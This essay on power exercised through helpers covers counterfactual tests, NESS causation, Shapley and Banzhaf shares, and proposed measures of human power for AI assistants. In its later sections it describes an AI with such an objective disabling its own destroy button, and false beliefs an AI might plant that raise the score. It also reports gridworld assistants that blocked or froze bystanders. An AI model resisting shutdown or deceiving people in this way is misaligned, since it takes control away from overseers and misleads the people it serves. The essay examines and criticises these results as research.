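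People can have structural power without being privileged. Abizadeh imagines a society with an effective norm that bystanders help anyone in danger, and he holds that everyone there has the power to get such help without acting. That would include a woman who faints on the pavement. She has no *ability* to get to the hospital, because she can't start the process, but she may have elicitory power to get there.

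Whether she has power over going to the hospital depends on how the bystanders treat her wishes. If they would take any unconscious person there, no matter what she would have wanted, she is in the same position as the resident with clean water. If they would respect a card in her purse refusing hospital treatment, as the doctors respected the wishes of Sen's patient, she has that power. Someone who cared only about her survival might prefer bystanders who would take her regardless.

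### When the helper shapes the wants

Varying a person's wants shows whether outcomes change with them, but not where the wants came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* begins with a driver who turns left at one junction and right at the next. Nobody is forcing him and no road is closed, so he seems completely free, but that impression might change when we consider why he made those turns.

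Suppose the woman now needs treatment every week, and the hospital offers it on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The neighbour drives her every Tuesday, as she wants. But he has errands near the hospital on Tuesdays, and he has persuaded her that the Thursday staff are careless, which is untrue. After a year she has wanted fifty-two Tuesday lifts and had all of them. The record would be the same if she had chosen Tuesday for her own reasons and he had moved his errands to suit her.

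If he would refuse to drive on a Thursday, the test can detect this. The judge imagines that the woman wants Thursday, changes nothing else, and finds that she gets no lift. But the judge might also consider how she would have come to want Thursday. Most likely his errands would have been on Thursdays, and he would have told her that the Tuesday staff were careless. He would then have driven her on Thursdays, and the lift would again have matched her wants. The immobile capitalist was credited with power by varying his wants in this more generous way. His wants and the tax rate change together because both depend on the economy, just as the woman's wants and her lifts both depend on the errands. It is hard to credit the capitalist with power on this basis and deny it to her.

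A more skilful neighbour would escape even the strict version. He would drive her on either day without complaint, but he makes sure that she never wants Thursday. If only her wants changed, the day of the lift would change too. She therefore has the power to go on a Thursday, yet he decides which day she goes every week by determining what she wants.

The old godfather is especially vulnerable to this because he can't leave his bed and knows only what his henchmen tell him. If they have their own reasons for wanting a police officer dead, they only have to tell him that the officer is building a case. The tyrant's religious adviser can influence the tyrant without lying. Abizadeh explains that it is useful to know who the powerful are because shaping their preferences is a way to obtain outcomes. But their helpers are often the people best placed to shape those preferences.

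Familiar warnings about adapted wants don't cover the woman's case, because she can have either day. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) describes a different case, a disabled person who can't move about freely but has become contented through resignation, so a measure of satisfaction would miss what he lacks. Varying his wants does reveal the problem, because he still couldn't go out if he wanted to. Similarly, when Pettit's prisoner learns to like his cell, the door stays locked whatever he prefers.

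### A condition on where the wants come from

Counting only wants that the helper has not influenced would be too strict. If an honest neighbour reads that the queues are shorter on Tuesdays and tells the woman, he changes what she wants, but she doesn't lose any control by listening to him. The rule would also imply that a patient who follows good medical advice loses her power over her own treatment.

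The two neighbours differ in what their influence responds to. A judge can show this by imagining that the facts about the hospital change and then, separately, that what suits the neighbour changes.

| Imagined change | Day she wants with the honest neighbour | Day she wants with the self-serving neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday becomes the better day for treatment | Thursday | Tuesday |
| His errands move to Thursday | Tuesday | Thursday |

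This suggests that a match between a person's wants and the outcomes shows she is in control only if, given the same relevant facts, she would have wanted the same things had the helper preferred a different outcome. The helper may still influence her wants by giving her information.

Pettit comes close to this condition when he says that making someone's hypothetical choices decisive gives her power only if those choices express something about her as she actually is. If she would want Thursday only because the neighbour had talked her into it, that wish expresses more about him than about her. Abizadeh's description of preferences as sensitive to judgement might also help. For example, someone who prefers vanilla sorbet purely for its taste might switch to chocolate on learning of a moral reason to avoid vanilla. He uses this to argue that people can be responsible for what they get without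 acting. But sensitivity to judgement can't replace the condition on origins, because the deceived woman's preference is also sensitive to judgement. She would change her mind if she learned the truth about the Thursday staff, but the neighbour controls what she hears.

The condition must also specify when the preferences are varied. Suppose a mother who loved the sea taught her daughter to love it, and thirty years later still drives her to the beach. If the mother had loved mountains instead, the daughter would probably want to go climbing. But if the mother stopped liking the sea tomorrow, the daughter would want to go to the beach just as much. Abizadeh's reasoning about old reputations implies that the mother exercised power over the daughter's wants in the past but isn't exercising it now. Someone judging this summer's trips should therefore vary the mother's preferences this summer,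 while someone judging the whole upbringing should vary her earlier preferences.

A person can meet the condition for one part of an outcome but not another. The neighbour may be able to talk the woman out of going to the hospital on Thursdays but not out of having treatment, so he controls which day she goes and she controls whether she goes at all.

The useful evidence comes from weeks when what she wanted differed from what was convenient for him, not from the number of lifts. If that never happened in a whole year, the nurse could wait until the neighbour is parking the car, tell the woman about the staff on both days, and ask which day she would like.

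## Dividing an outcome between the person and the helper

The woman wanted to go to the hospital, asked her neighbour for a lift and got one. A judge may still want to know how much of her arrival to credit to each of them. If two people carry forty logs into a shed, an observer can divide the outcome by counting the logs each person carried. The woman's journey can't be divided this way, because she and her neighbour didn't each supply a separate part of it. The obvious method is to imagine that one of them was absent and see what would be missing.

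### Would it have happened without her?

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) defines an agent's counterfactual impact under this method as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without them. The woman gets credit for her whole arrival at the hospital, because the neighbour wouldn't have driven her if she hadn't asked. He also gets credit for the whole arrival, because she would have stayed at home if he hadn't driven. If the arrival has a value of 1, their credits add up to 2.

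*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* warns against adding up each actor's impact when several actors are all necessary to the outcome. In its example, three parties each make a difference of $1 billion, but it would be wrong to conclude that they made a difference of $3 billion together.

Dividing everyone's credit by the number of people involved would fix these cases but not others. Suppose a second neighbour had also heard the woman knocking and would have driven her if the first had stayed at home. The subtraction then gives the man who drove no credit, while the woman still gets all of it. Sempere's example is the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so each man's counterfactual impact is zero, and it remains zero when divided by two.

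The subtraction is useful for deciding what to do. The second neighbour should ask what difference it would make if he went too. Since it would make none, he can stay home. But people who treat these differences as credit and compete for it can end up with a worse result. Sempere discusses a case in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each and can either fund one project together, worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project needs both of them, so each could claim all 15 units for it, but only 10 for a separate project. If both want as much credit as possible, they choose the joint project, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20.

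### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

Abizadeh describes a victim tied up in the boot of a car near a cliff. Three assassins want to push the car over. None of them is strong enough to do it alone, but any two are, and all three push. Together they kill the victim, yet each can truthfully say that he made no difference, because the victim would still have died if any one of them had stayed at home.

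Legal theorists handle such cases with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An action contributed to an outcome if some set of conditions that actually held was sufficient for the outcome with that action but not without it. Any two of the three assassins' pushes were enough to move the car, but no single push was, so each push passes the test. Abizadeh concludes that each assassin is a partial cause of the death and has some degree of power-with the others. He thinks theorists who follow Dahl overlook this kind of power because they look only for what would not otherwise have happened.

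The woman's request and the neighbour's driving both pass the test, because together they were enough and neither was enough alone. The neighbour passes even if another man was ready to drive instead, so he no longer loses credit because of someone who didn't drive.

However, some actions that contributed nothing also pass the NESS test. In another of Abizadeh's cases, an assassin shoots a man who appears to be asleep, unaware that a rival shot him dead half an hour earlier. The later shot passes because it would have been sufficient to kill him, but it came too late to cause the death. The hospital case could have the same problem if the woman had also booked a taxi that reached her house ten minutes after she left. A judge therefore has to exclude actions that another cause forestalled. Abizadeh leaves open exactly how to formulate that condition.

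### From a test to a share

An action either passes the NESS test or fails it, but Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, use the test to calculate shares by counting how often each action passes. In their benign version of the assassins example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger, though any two of them could have done it. Each of the three possible pairs has two necessary members, so there are six instances of necessity. Each walker accounts for two of the six and so has a third of the causal contribution.

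Each person's share depends on which sets of voters a judge counts. Braham and van Hees imagine a committee of five that adopts a proposal if the first member votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. A judge could count only the sets of voters who could pass the proposal with no spare members. The first member then appears in one set, on her own, while each of the others appears in three. Her share is 1/13 and each of theirs is 3/13, although she could have passed the proposal alone. Braham and van Hees therefore allow spare members, as long as someone in the set is necessary. The first member is then necessary in 11 sets and each of the others in 3, so her share is 11/23 and each of theirs is 3/23.

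This method gives the woman and the neighbour half each for the drive. It would do the same if three more neighbours had been willing to take her, because those three would have done nothing that evening. Braham and van Hees say that they measure what people have done, and that a measure of what people can do is still missing. Their shares therefore suit the claim that she brought about her arrival this time. They leave out the three spare neighbours, who matter a good deal to the claim that she can get herself there.

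### One person and several helpers

Game theory offers two well-known ways to take the spare neighbours into account. Suppose that a group can get the woman to the hospital if and only if it includes her and at least one of *k* interchangeable helpers. Such a group is worth 1, and any other group is worth 0.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953. Each player's share is the average difference they make by joining, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. The woman makes the trip possible when she joins after at least one helper, which happens in every order except those where she comes first. She comes first in one out of every *k* + 1 orders, so her share is *k*/(*k* + 1). The helpers divide the remaining 1/(*k* + 1) equally.

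The Banzhaf index uses groups instead of orders. A player's score is the probability that their joining would turn a failure into a success if each of the other players joined or stayed out on the toss of a fair coin. The woman's joining does this unless every helper stays out, which has probability 2^(−*k*), so her score is 1 − 2^(−*k*). A helper makes the difference only if the woman joins and all the other helpers stay out. That requires *k* coins to fall the right way, so each helper scores 2^(−*k*).

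| Helpers | Her Shapley share | Each helper's Shapley share | Her Banzhaf score | Each helper's Banzhaf score | Sum of Banzhaf scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 5/4 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/20 | 15/16 | 1/16 | 19/16 |

When there is one helper, he can stop the trip as surely as she can. When there are four, any one of them can refuse without stopping it, but nobody can take her place. Both measures capture this, and her figure rises as the helpers become easier to replace. Sempere applies the Shapley value to the same game in the form of an organisation with one vacancy and several equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The more applicants there are, the more of the credit goes to the organisation. (Sempere's figure of 85.71 per cent for seven applicants is really the figure for six.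 With seven, the organisation gets 87.5 per cent.)

In this game, the woman's Banzhaf score is also her decisiveness in Barry's sense, calculated as if the helpers decided by tossing coins. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, find it ironic that Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as "a mere gimmick" and then unwittingly reinvented the measure behind it, which Lionel Penrose had published in 1946.

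The coins also help explain why the two measures differ. With four helpers, her Banzhaf score is 15/16 because the tosses are independent, so four refusals in a row are unlikely. Felsenthal and Machover mention that Philip Straffin showed in 1977 how to obtain the Shapley figures from a different assumption about chance. Suppose that everyone has the same probability *p* of saying yes, but the judge knows nothing about *p* and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* helpers says yes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The average over all values of *p* is *k*/(*k* + 1), or 4/5 with four helpers. This is lower than 15/16 because one refusal is now evidence that the others on the street are likely to refuse too.

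Neither figure predicts how often the person will get the outcome. If the only neighbour agrees to help on 90 nights in 100, the nurse should expect the woman to reach the hospital that often, and it would be absurd to treat her half share of the power as her chance of getting back.

### A prize or an influence

Felsenthal and Machover argue that people have long confused two ideas of voting power: a voter's expected share of a fixed prize and a voter's influence over whether something happens. The Shapley–Shubik index, which applies the Shapley value to voting, belongs to the first idea, and Penrose's measure belongs to the second. The sociologist James Coleman objected to the first idea in 1971, arguing that committees usually have no prize to divide. They decide whether to act, and the consequences come with the action. The same is true of the hospital trip, because an arrival can't be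 divided into shares.

Sometimes, though, there is a prize to divide. If a charity paid £100 for getting the woman to the hospital, a rule whose shares always add up to £100 would be useful. Sempere recommends the Shapley value partly because it is the only rule with four simple properties: the shares add up to the total, equivalent players get equal shares, a player who never makes any difference gets nothing, and a player's share in two games added together is the sum of their shares in each.

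Braham and van Hees doubt that this last property makes sense for causes. Combining two situations can change what causes what, so there is no reason to expect the old shares to add up to the new ones. Felsenthal and Machover object to the proof behind Shapley and Martin Shubik's claim that any other way of assigning power in a committee was either equivalent to theirs or inconsistent. The proof covers cooperative games in general, but it doesn't work for the all-or-nothing games that represent committees, because adding two of those together doesn't produce another one. The hospital trip is also an all-or-nothing game, so the same objection applies. The Shapley value may still be a fair way to divide £100, but anyone who uses it has to argue that it is fair.

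### What a share leaves out

With four neighbours, the Shapley value would give the woman £80 of the charity's money and each neighbour £5. The man who drove her across town at three in the morning would get the same £5 as the three who stayed asleep, because his share reflects how replaceable he was before anyone knew who would drive. Braham and van Hees's division, with half each for the woman and the driver, seems more accurate for what they did that night.

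Neither method accounts for who came up with the plan. If a trip needs both the woman and her neighbour, she gets half whether she thinks of taking a taxi when his car won't start or waits for him to think of it.

Skill counts only if it is scarce. If the neighbour is the only person in the street who can drive, he is as necessary as the woman and gets half. If everybody can drive, his share falls, although he drives just as well. An unskilled man who had the only key to the car park would get as much as the only driver.

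Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, think it is a mistake to look for a single degree of causation. They imagine that one of them had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in most of the hours on tasks anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. The others may owe the most gratitude to the author with the idea, and may also think she should do the revisions. To say who contributed more, we first need to know what kind of contribution is meant.

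They support this with Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem. A judge who wants to combine rankings by ideas, hours and words into one overall ranking needs a method that works whatever the rankings are. The method should put one author ahead of another if every ranking does, and compare two authors without regard to where a third ranks. No single ranking should always decide the result. Arrow proved that no method can meet all these conditions when there are three or more authors to rank. His theorem concerns rankings, so a judge who could measure ideas and hours on a common scale might avoid this problem. But the judge would then have to decide how many hours an idea is worth, which depends on what the credit is for. Someone thanking the authors and someone assigning the revisions could reasonably choose different rates.

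Assigning praise and blame requires still more information. Braham and van Hees describe soldiers who must obey the most senior officer if orders conflict. A junior officer orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner, and a senior officer who is present stays silent. The order and the silence are both necessary for the execution, so each officer has half of the causal contribution. But the senior officer is more responsible, because he had the authority to stop the execution.

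The shares also depend on whether the helpers could combine to refuse. Suppose the four neighbours agree that none of them will drive until the woman moves her caravan. They now act as one player, who is as necessary as she is. Her Shapley share falls from 4/5 to 1/2 and her Banzhaf score from 15/16 to 1/2, although the street still has the same four drivers and cars. The original figures don't reflect this possibility because they are calculated as if each neighbour decides separately.

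Splitting one helper into several players, each of them necessary, also lowers the woman's share. If the judge counts the neighbour's wife separately because she keeps the car keys, there are three necessary players, and the woman's share drops from a half to a third. Sempere gives an example with invented figures, in which a government vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders raise the number to 3.5 million. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one player, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, even though the reminders reached the same people. A judge who reports a share should therefore say who counted as a separate player, and why.

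### Adding up powers

Shapley shares add up to one because the method divides a fixed total, but the powers of a group's members have no fixed total. In a committee of three that needs a unanimous vote, a member makes the difference only if both of the others vote yes, so each member's Banzhaf score is 1/4 and the scores add up to 3/4. If the committee changes to majority voting, a member makes the difference whenever the other two disagree, so each score rises to 1/2 and the sum to 3/2. The change gives every member more influence over whether a proposal passes, but their Shapley shares are a third each under both rules.

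Many researchers have rescaled Banzhaf scores to add up to one and then mistaken a smaller share for a loss of power. Felsenthal and Machover admit that they once did this themselves. In their example, a committee has four members, one of whom has no vote, and a proposal passes only if the other three all support it. Each voting member scores 1/4 and has a third of the total. If the fourth member gets a vote and a proposal still needs three, everyone scores 3/8 and has a quarter of the total. The original voters each have a smaller share but more power, since a proposal no longer fails whenever one of their colleagues objects.

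The woman can get to the hospital on 90 nights in 100, and the neighbour can get her there on the same 90 nights if she wants to go. Both claims are true, and neither number has to be reduced to account for the other. But adding them would suggest 180 arrivals in 100 nights, because it would count the same capacity twice, once from her side and once from his. It would be a similar mistake to add her power to reach the hospital and her power to get the neighbour to drive, because his driving is how she gets there.

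The nights each of her alternatives covers can't be added up either. If two neighbours are each available on 90 nights in 100, independently of each other, she can get help on 99 nights, not 180, because the second is useful only on the ten nights when the first is away.

Adding people's power together makes sense when they could get separate results on the same night. If two women live in different streets, and each has a neighbour who would drive her on 90 nights in 100, they can expect 1.8 arrivals between them on a night when both fall ill. If they share one neighbour, who has a two-seater and time for one trip, they can expect only 0.9. Each woman's own figure is still 0.9 on nights when the other is well, so assessing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. The same care is needed with any unit of power, including the bits that one formal measure uses. A council that adds up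 a hundred residents' access to the town's only night taxi may get a fair estimate for an ordinary week, when they fall ill on different nights, but its total would be far too high for the night of a gas explosion, when many would need the taxi at once.

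## Measuring human power when the helper is an AI

The woman has to accept her neighbour as he is, but the developers of an AI system can choose what to train it to pursue, and some researchers think they should choose human power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that AI systems should act to increase people's power over the long run and to spread it fairly. They worry that automated decisions will otherwise disempower people gradually. They also doubt the more obvious plan of having the system learn what each person wants and help them get it, because people's goals change and nobody can infer them reliably from behaviour. Their proposal avoids this problem because a system can keep many goals within a person's reach without inferring which one she has.

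An AI system designed to increase human power needs a numerical measure of that power, and so do people who only want to monitor it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that people may hand control to AI systems in many small, unremarkable steps, so the loss is easy to miss unless somebody measures it.

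### Influence without goals

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that they called empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their description of it as "how much control or influence" an agent has, and gives the formula for a series of *n* actions *A* and the observation *O* that follows them:

> empowerment = max I(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ ; *O*ₙ)

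I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the observation reduces uncertainty about the actions. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions, including at random. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the way of choosing that reaches this maximum shows only how much influence is available, not what the agent will do. If chance plays no part, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can produce and tell apart. A woman whose car can take her to any of four places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

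Empowerment counts the results a person can bring about, whether or not anybody wants them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show the problem with an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives her a board of seven switches. At each move she can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences and her empowerment is 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the board and lets her reach whichever goal she likes. She can then reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third move, or never reach any. That makes 13 possibilities, or 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches and block all her goals.

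They also consider measuring how much an observer could learn, from what happens, about which goal the person was pursuing. Suppose a car takes the woman to the station when she asks for the hospital, and to the hospital when she asks for the station. An observer who knows about the swap can work out what she wanted as easily as before. In their example with two goals, the observer learns 0.9 bits with or without the swap, while the person's chance of getting what she wants drops from 0.9 to zero. (She could get round the swap by asking for the wrong place, but the calculation assumes that she behaves as she did before.)

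### The chance of reaching each goal

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead. They define a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person would have what she wanted. For each goal *g* that a person *h* might have, they ask how likely she would be to reach it from the present state *s* if she pursued it. They call the answer her goal-attainment capability, *C*. It is 1 if the goal already holds, and 0 if the story has ended and the goal doesn't hold. In every other state,

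> *C*ₕ(*s*, *g*) = γₕ × the expected value of *C*ₕ(*s*′, *g*), where *s*′ depends on *s*, πₕ(*g*), π₋ₕ and πᵣ

Here *s*′ is the next state, and γₕ is a discount slightly below 1, which makes goals count for less the longer they take. The three πs are policies, or rules for how to act in each state. The person follows πₕ(*g*) when pursuing *g*, other people follow π₋ₕ, and the AI follows πᵣ (*r* for robot). Applying the formula repeatedly gives the discounted probability that she reaches the goal.

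Because of the term πᵣ, the helper's work counts as the woman's own. If she tells an AI to send a car and it does, her capability rises as much as if she had driven herself there just as reliably and quickly. The formula does not depend on who drove or on whether she could have forced the AI to comply.

Her individual power combines these capabilities across all her possible goals:

> *I*ₕ(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*ₕ(*s*, *g*)^ζ, summed over every goal *g*

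The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so goals she can reach reliably count for more. With an exponent of 2, two goals she can reach for certain contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals she can each reach half the time contribute only 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. For instance, relabeling the goals or adding an unreachable one shouldn't change a person's power, and her power in two unrelated matters should add up. The axioms don't fix the exponent. Heitzig and Potham set it at 2 for a reason the next example shows.

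### Five cars

Suppose the woman can't drive and relies on an AI that sends cars. She has four possible goals: the hospital, the pharmacy, her sister's house and the station. The table uses an exponent of 2 and no discounting. Its last column gives Klyubin's measure for the same cars.

| What the car does | Her chance of each goal if she pursues it | Sum of squares | Individual power, bits | Empowerment, bits |
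|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes where she asks | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Goes where she asks with probability 0.9, otherwise doesn't come | 0.9 each | 3.24 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| Goes where she asks with probability 0.5, otherwise doesn't come | 0.5 each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the hospital whatever she does | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one of the four at random | 0.25 each | 0.25 | −2 | 0 |

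Heitzig and Potham describe the person as all-powerful in the first case and "nature" as all-powerful in the last. They think these two cases should be equally far from zero, which requires an exponent of 2. The comparison is loose, since a random car has no goals.

The third and fourth cars both score 0, but asking raises her chance of reaching any of the four places from zero to a half with the third car and makes no difference with the fourth. Brian Barry's concept of decisiveness and Klyubin's measure both distinguish the two cars. Individual power combines how much she controls with how reliably she gets what she asks for, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that she controls nothing.

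A score above 0 is more informative, because it shows that outcomes vary with her wants, as Pettit and Abizadeh both require. If the car's destination had nothing to do with what she wanted, her four chances could add up to no more than 1, since she can only end up in one place. Their squares couldn't add up to more than 1 either, so luck alone would give her a power of 0 or less in this example.

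This depends on leaving out the goal of staying at home, which she has already achieved. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one goal, which prevents negative scores. Adding "at home" to the list adds 1 to each sum. The car that ignores her then scores 1 bit and the random car scores 0.32, so a positive score no longer shows that she controls anything.

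The score also depends on how finely the goals are divided. If each of the four places has two entrances, and the second car will take her to either one with probability 0.9, listing the entrances as separate goals raises her power from 1.70 to 2.70 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximising the score could exploit the choice of goals, and don't claim that any measure they compare would be a safe objective on its own.

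### Which account of power the formula follows

The capability term is a graded version of the conditional analysis of ability, because it concerns what would happen if the person pursued the goal. It starts from her actual state and what the AI would actually do, so it measures what Morriss called ableness. It also fits Abizadeh's account of power with the help of others, because it includes the AI's help without requiring that she command the AI. Heitzig and Potham name Sen's work on capabilities as their inspiration.

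The formula treats human helpers and the AI differently. It averages over the goals other people might have, much as Dowding varied other people's preferences, but takes the AI's policy as given. A neighbour's help therefore counts only to the extent that he would still give it if his goals were different, while the AI's help counts in full.

The measure predicts a person's behaviour using a model of what she would do if she had the goal. If a woman couldn't bring herself to ask for a car, the measure doesn't count the trip as within her power, which seems right. But it also doesn't count the trip for a woman who could easily ask but wouldn't, because the model includes only what each woman would do.

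The model can also allow for human mistakes, which limits how many options a power-maximising AI would offer. Suppose each option leads to a different goal, and a person facing *k* options picks the one she wants with probability *e*^β/(*e*^β + *k* − 1), where a higher β means a more careful chooser. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). They present this as an advantage over Klyubin's measure, since an AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. But with their exponent of ζ = 2 and a β of 3, the best number is 19, and the person would choose wrongly 47 per cent of the time. As β rises, the AI offers more options and her error rate approaches one half. Someone asking for a hospital would surely prefer fewer options. The exponent would have to be about 10 to raise the rate of correct choices to 90 per cent.

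The formula only partly covers outcomes a person gets without giving an order. The AI can't observe her goal and responds to the state of the world, so what she wants can affect it only through what she does. A groan is enough if the AI notices it. Abizadeh's old godfather, whose henchmen act on wishes he has never expressed, would get no credit for their guesses, because he would act the same way if his wishes changed.

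The formula also doesn't account for where wants come from. It adds up all the goals the woman might have, whichever one she actually has. If the neighbour would drive her on either day but makes sure she never wants to go on Thursday, his influence on her wants would not change her score.

False beliefs can even raise the score. Heitzig and Potham (2025) gave an example when they first set out the proposal in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Two people can each hold firm or give way. If both give way, each reaches her goal with probability 3/4. If only one gives way, she has a chance of 1/3 and the other succeeds for certain. If both hold firm, each has a chance of 1/6. Giving way therefore improves a person's chance only if the other holds firm. If an AI falsely convinces each of them that the other will hold firm, both give way, and their combined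 score is higher than if they had known the truth.

### Two experiments in small grids

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan made of squares. A simulated person couldn't open the locked door between her and the square she wanted to reach. A robot could, but it didn't know which square she wanted, so every open square counted as a possible goal. The robot first learned a model of how she would act for each goal, then learned how to act to increase her power. They trained it five times from different random starting points, and each time it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

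This simulation shows that an AI can discover a useful series of steps from the measure alone. But with one person and one obstacle, it couldn't show much about dependence. Once the door was open, the person could go through it whether or not the robot kept working. The measure itself doesn't reward handing over the key, so a robot that kept it and opened the door whenever she approached would have given her nearly the same score, less a small discount for any delay.

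In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a third party. In their five-by-five grids, an assistant helps one person, the user, while a bystander pursues their own goals. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained assistants either to maximise a version of the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. The table shows how often the bystander's empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

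| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had any reason to harm the bystander, but some stood on the bystander's goal and others blocked the way with boxes. The 96 per cent figure comes from assistants that froze the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants that maximised empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had less to gain from freezing anyone. More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander, but the choice of objective mattered much more when assistants could act anywhere.

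The comparison with a random assistant affects some of these results. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant didn't move it. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident, so the bystander counts as disempowered, even though they would have been just as stuck with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment in 110 further layouts. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

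Heitzig and Potham combine people's power into a total, −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*ₕ), where *I*ₕ is each person's power in bits and ξ sets how much inequality lowers the total. A plain sum would let an assistant take all of one person's power if another gained enough. With ξ = 1, two people who have 1 bit each contribute a half each, so the sum inside the logarithm is 1. If the AI reduces one of them to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and the total falls, however much the other gains. The total also involves less double counting than separate assessments would, because each person's figure allows for what the others may be doing with the same AI. Their gridworld had only one person, so it didn't test this total.

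### Why the AI protects itself

Heitzig and Potham also worked out how an AI with their objective would treat its own off switch. They imagine one person and an AI with two buttons, one that pauses and restarts it and one that destroys it permanently. The AI can enable or disable either button. In their simulated case, the person's power is 100 while the AI is running and 90 without it. These are effective numbers of goals, before taking the logarithm, so the AI's help adds only about 0.15 bits. Each working button adds 1 to her power because it gives her another thing she can choose to do.

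A working pause button therefore gains her 1 goal, but she loses 10 for as long as the AI is paused. The AI leaves the button enabled if her chance of pressing it at any step is below about 1 in 11. A working destroy button also gains her 1 goal, but if she ever presses it, she loses 10 at every later step. In the 2025 version of the analysis, if she has a 1 in 100 chance of pressing each button at every step, the AI won't enable both, however little its help is worth. If the chance that she destroys it is 1 in 1,000, it enables both only if she would keep at least about 92 of her 100 goals without it. So the AI usually lets people pause it but stops them from destroying it.

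That follows from counting the AI's help as the person's power, since by that standard she could do less without it. But suppose the neighbour refused to let the woman end his evening visits, arguing that she would get to fewer places without them. She would lose what Pettit calls virtual control, which depends on being able to change an arrangement that no longer suits her. The formula counts the power to end the arrangement as one goal among a hundred, because its axioms rule out treating any goal as special. The person also keeps her buttons only as long as the AI expects her to use them very rarely.

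Heitzig and Potham reply that it isn't clear whether such refusals are undesirable, since they happen only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. Their reply depends on the formula measuring the right thing, which a critic of the refusals would deny. It also depends on the AI's estimate of its own usefulness. An AI that estimated her power without its help at 10 goals, when it was really 90, would disable the pause button for no good reason. Heitzig and Potham do warn that convenient errors in an AI's model of the world could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

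### The AI helpful, absent and hostile

The proposed remedy for dependence is to make the AI plan for its own failure. Its model of the world would include a small chance, at every step, that it stops working and does nothing. This is meant to discourage arrangements in which people need the AI too much. The model could also include a small chance that the AI becomes permanently corrupted. From that point on, the calculation reverses the sign of human power, so the AI has to plan for a successor that tries to make people as powerless as possible.

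The hedge gives the robot in the gridworld a reason to hand over the key, and it should also make a destroy button more valuable. Suppose a corrupted AI would leave the person with 5 goals, and destroying it would bring her back to 90. Pressing the button would then gain her 85 goals if the AI were corrupted and lose her 10 if it weren't. The button would help only if the corrupted AI couldn't disable it first.

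The hedge's protection depends on the chance of failure its designers choose. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a related problem in an evolutionary model, where people either keep up their independent abilities or rely on AI, and only the independent ones reproduce during an AI failure. Some risk of failure is enough to rule out complete dependence. But if failures are rare, too little independence may survive for people to keep control of the AI. Small risks also build up, because the model has many generations of AI in each human generation. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per AI generation becomes about an 11 per cent chance of at least one failure over 120 AI generations. A designer who entered only the smaller figure, and had the AI look only a step or two ahead, would get very little protection.

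A judge can avoid choosing a probability by calculating the person's power three times, with the AI helpful, absent and hostile. The following figures are invented and use an exponent of 2. The goals are the four destinations and being at home, which is included because the score would be minus infinity if no goal were attainable. With the AI's help, each of the three women reaches any destination with probability 0.9.

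| The woman's situation | AI helpful | AI absent | AI hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can ring for taxis, though the AI could cancel some of them | 2.08 bits | 1.83 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Has almost no other way to travel | 2.08 bits | 0.06 bits | 0 bits |
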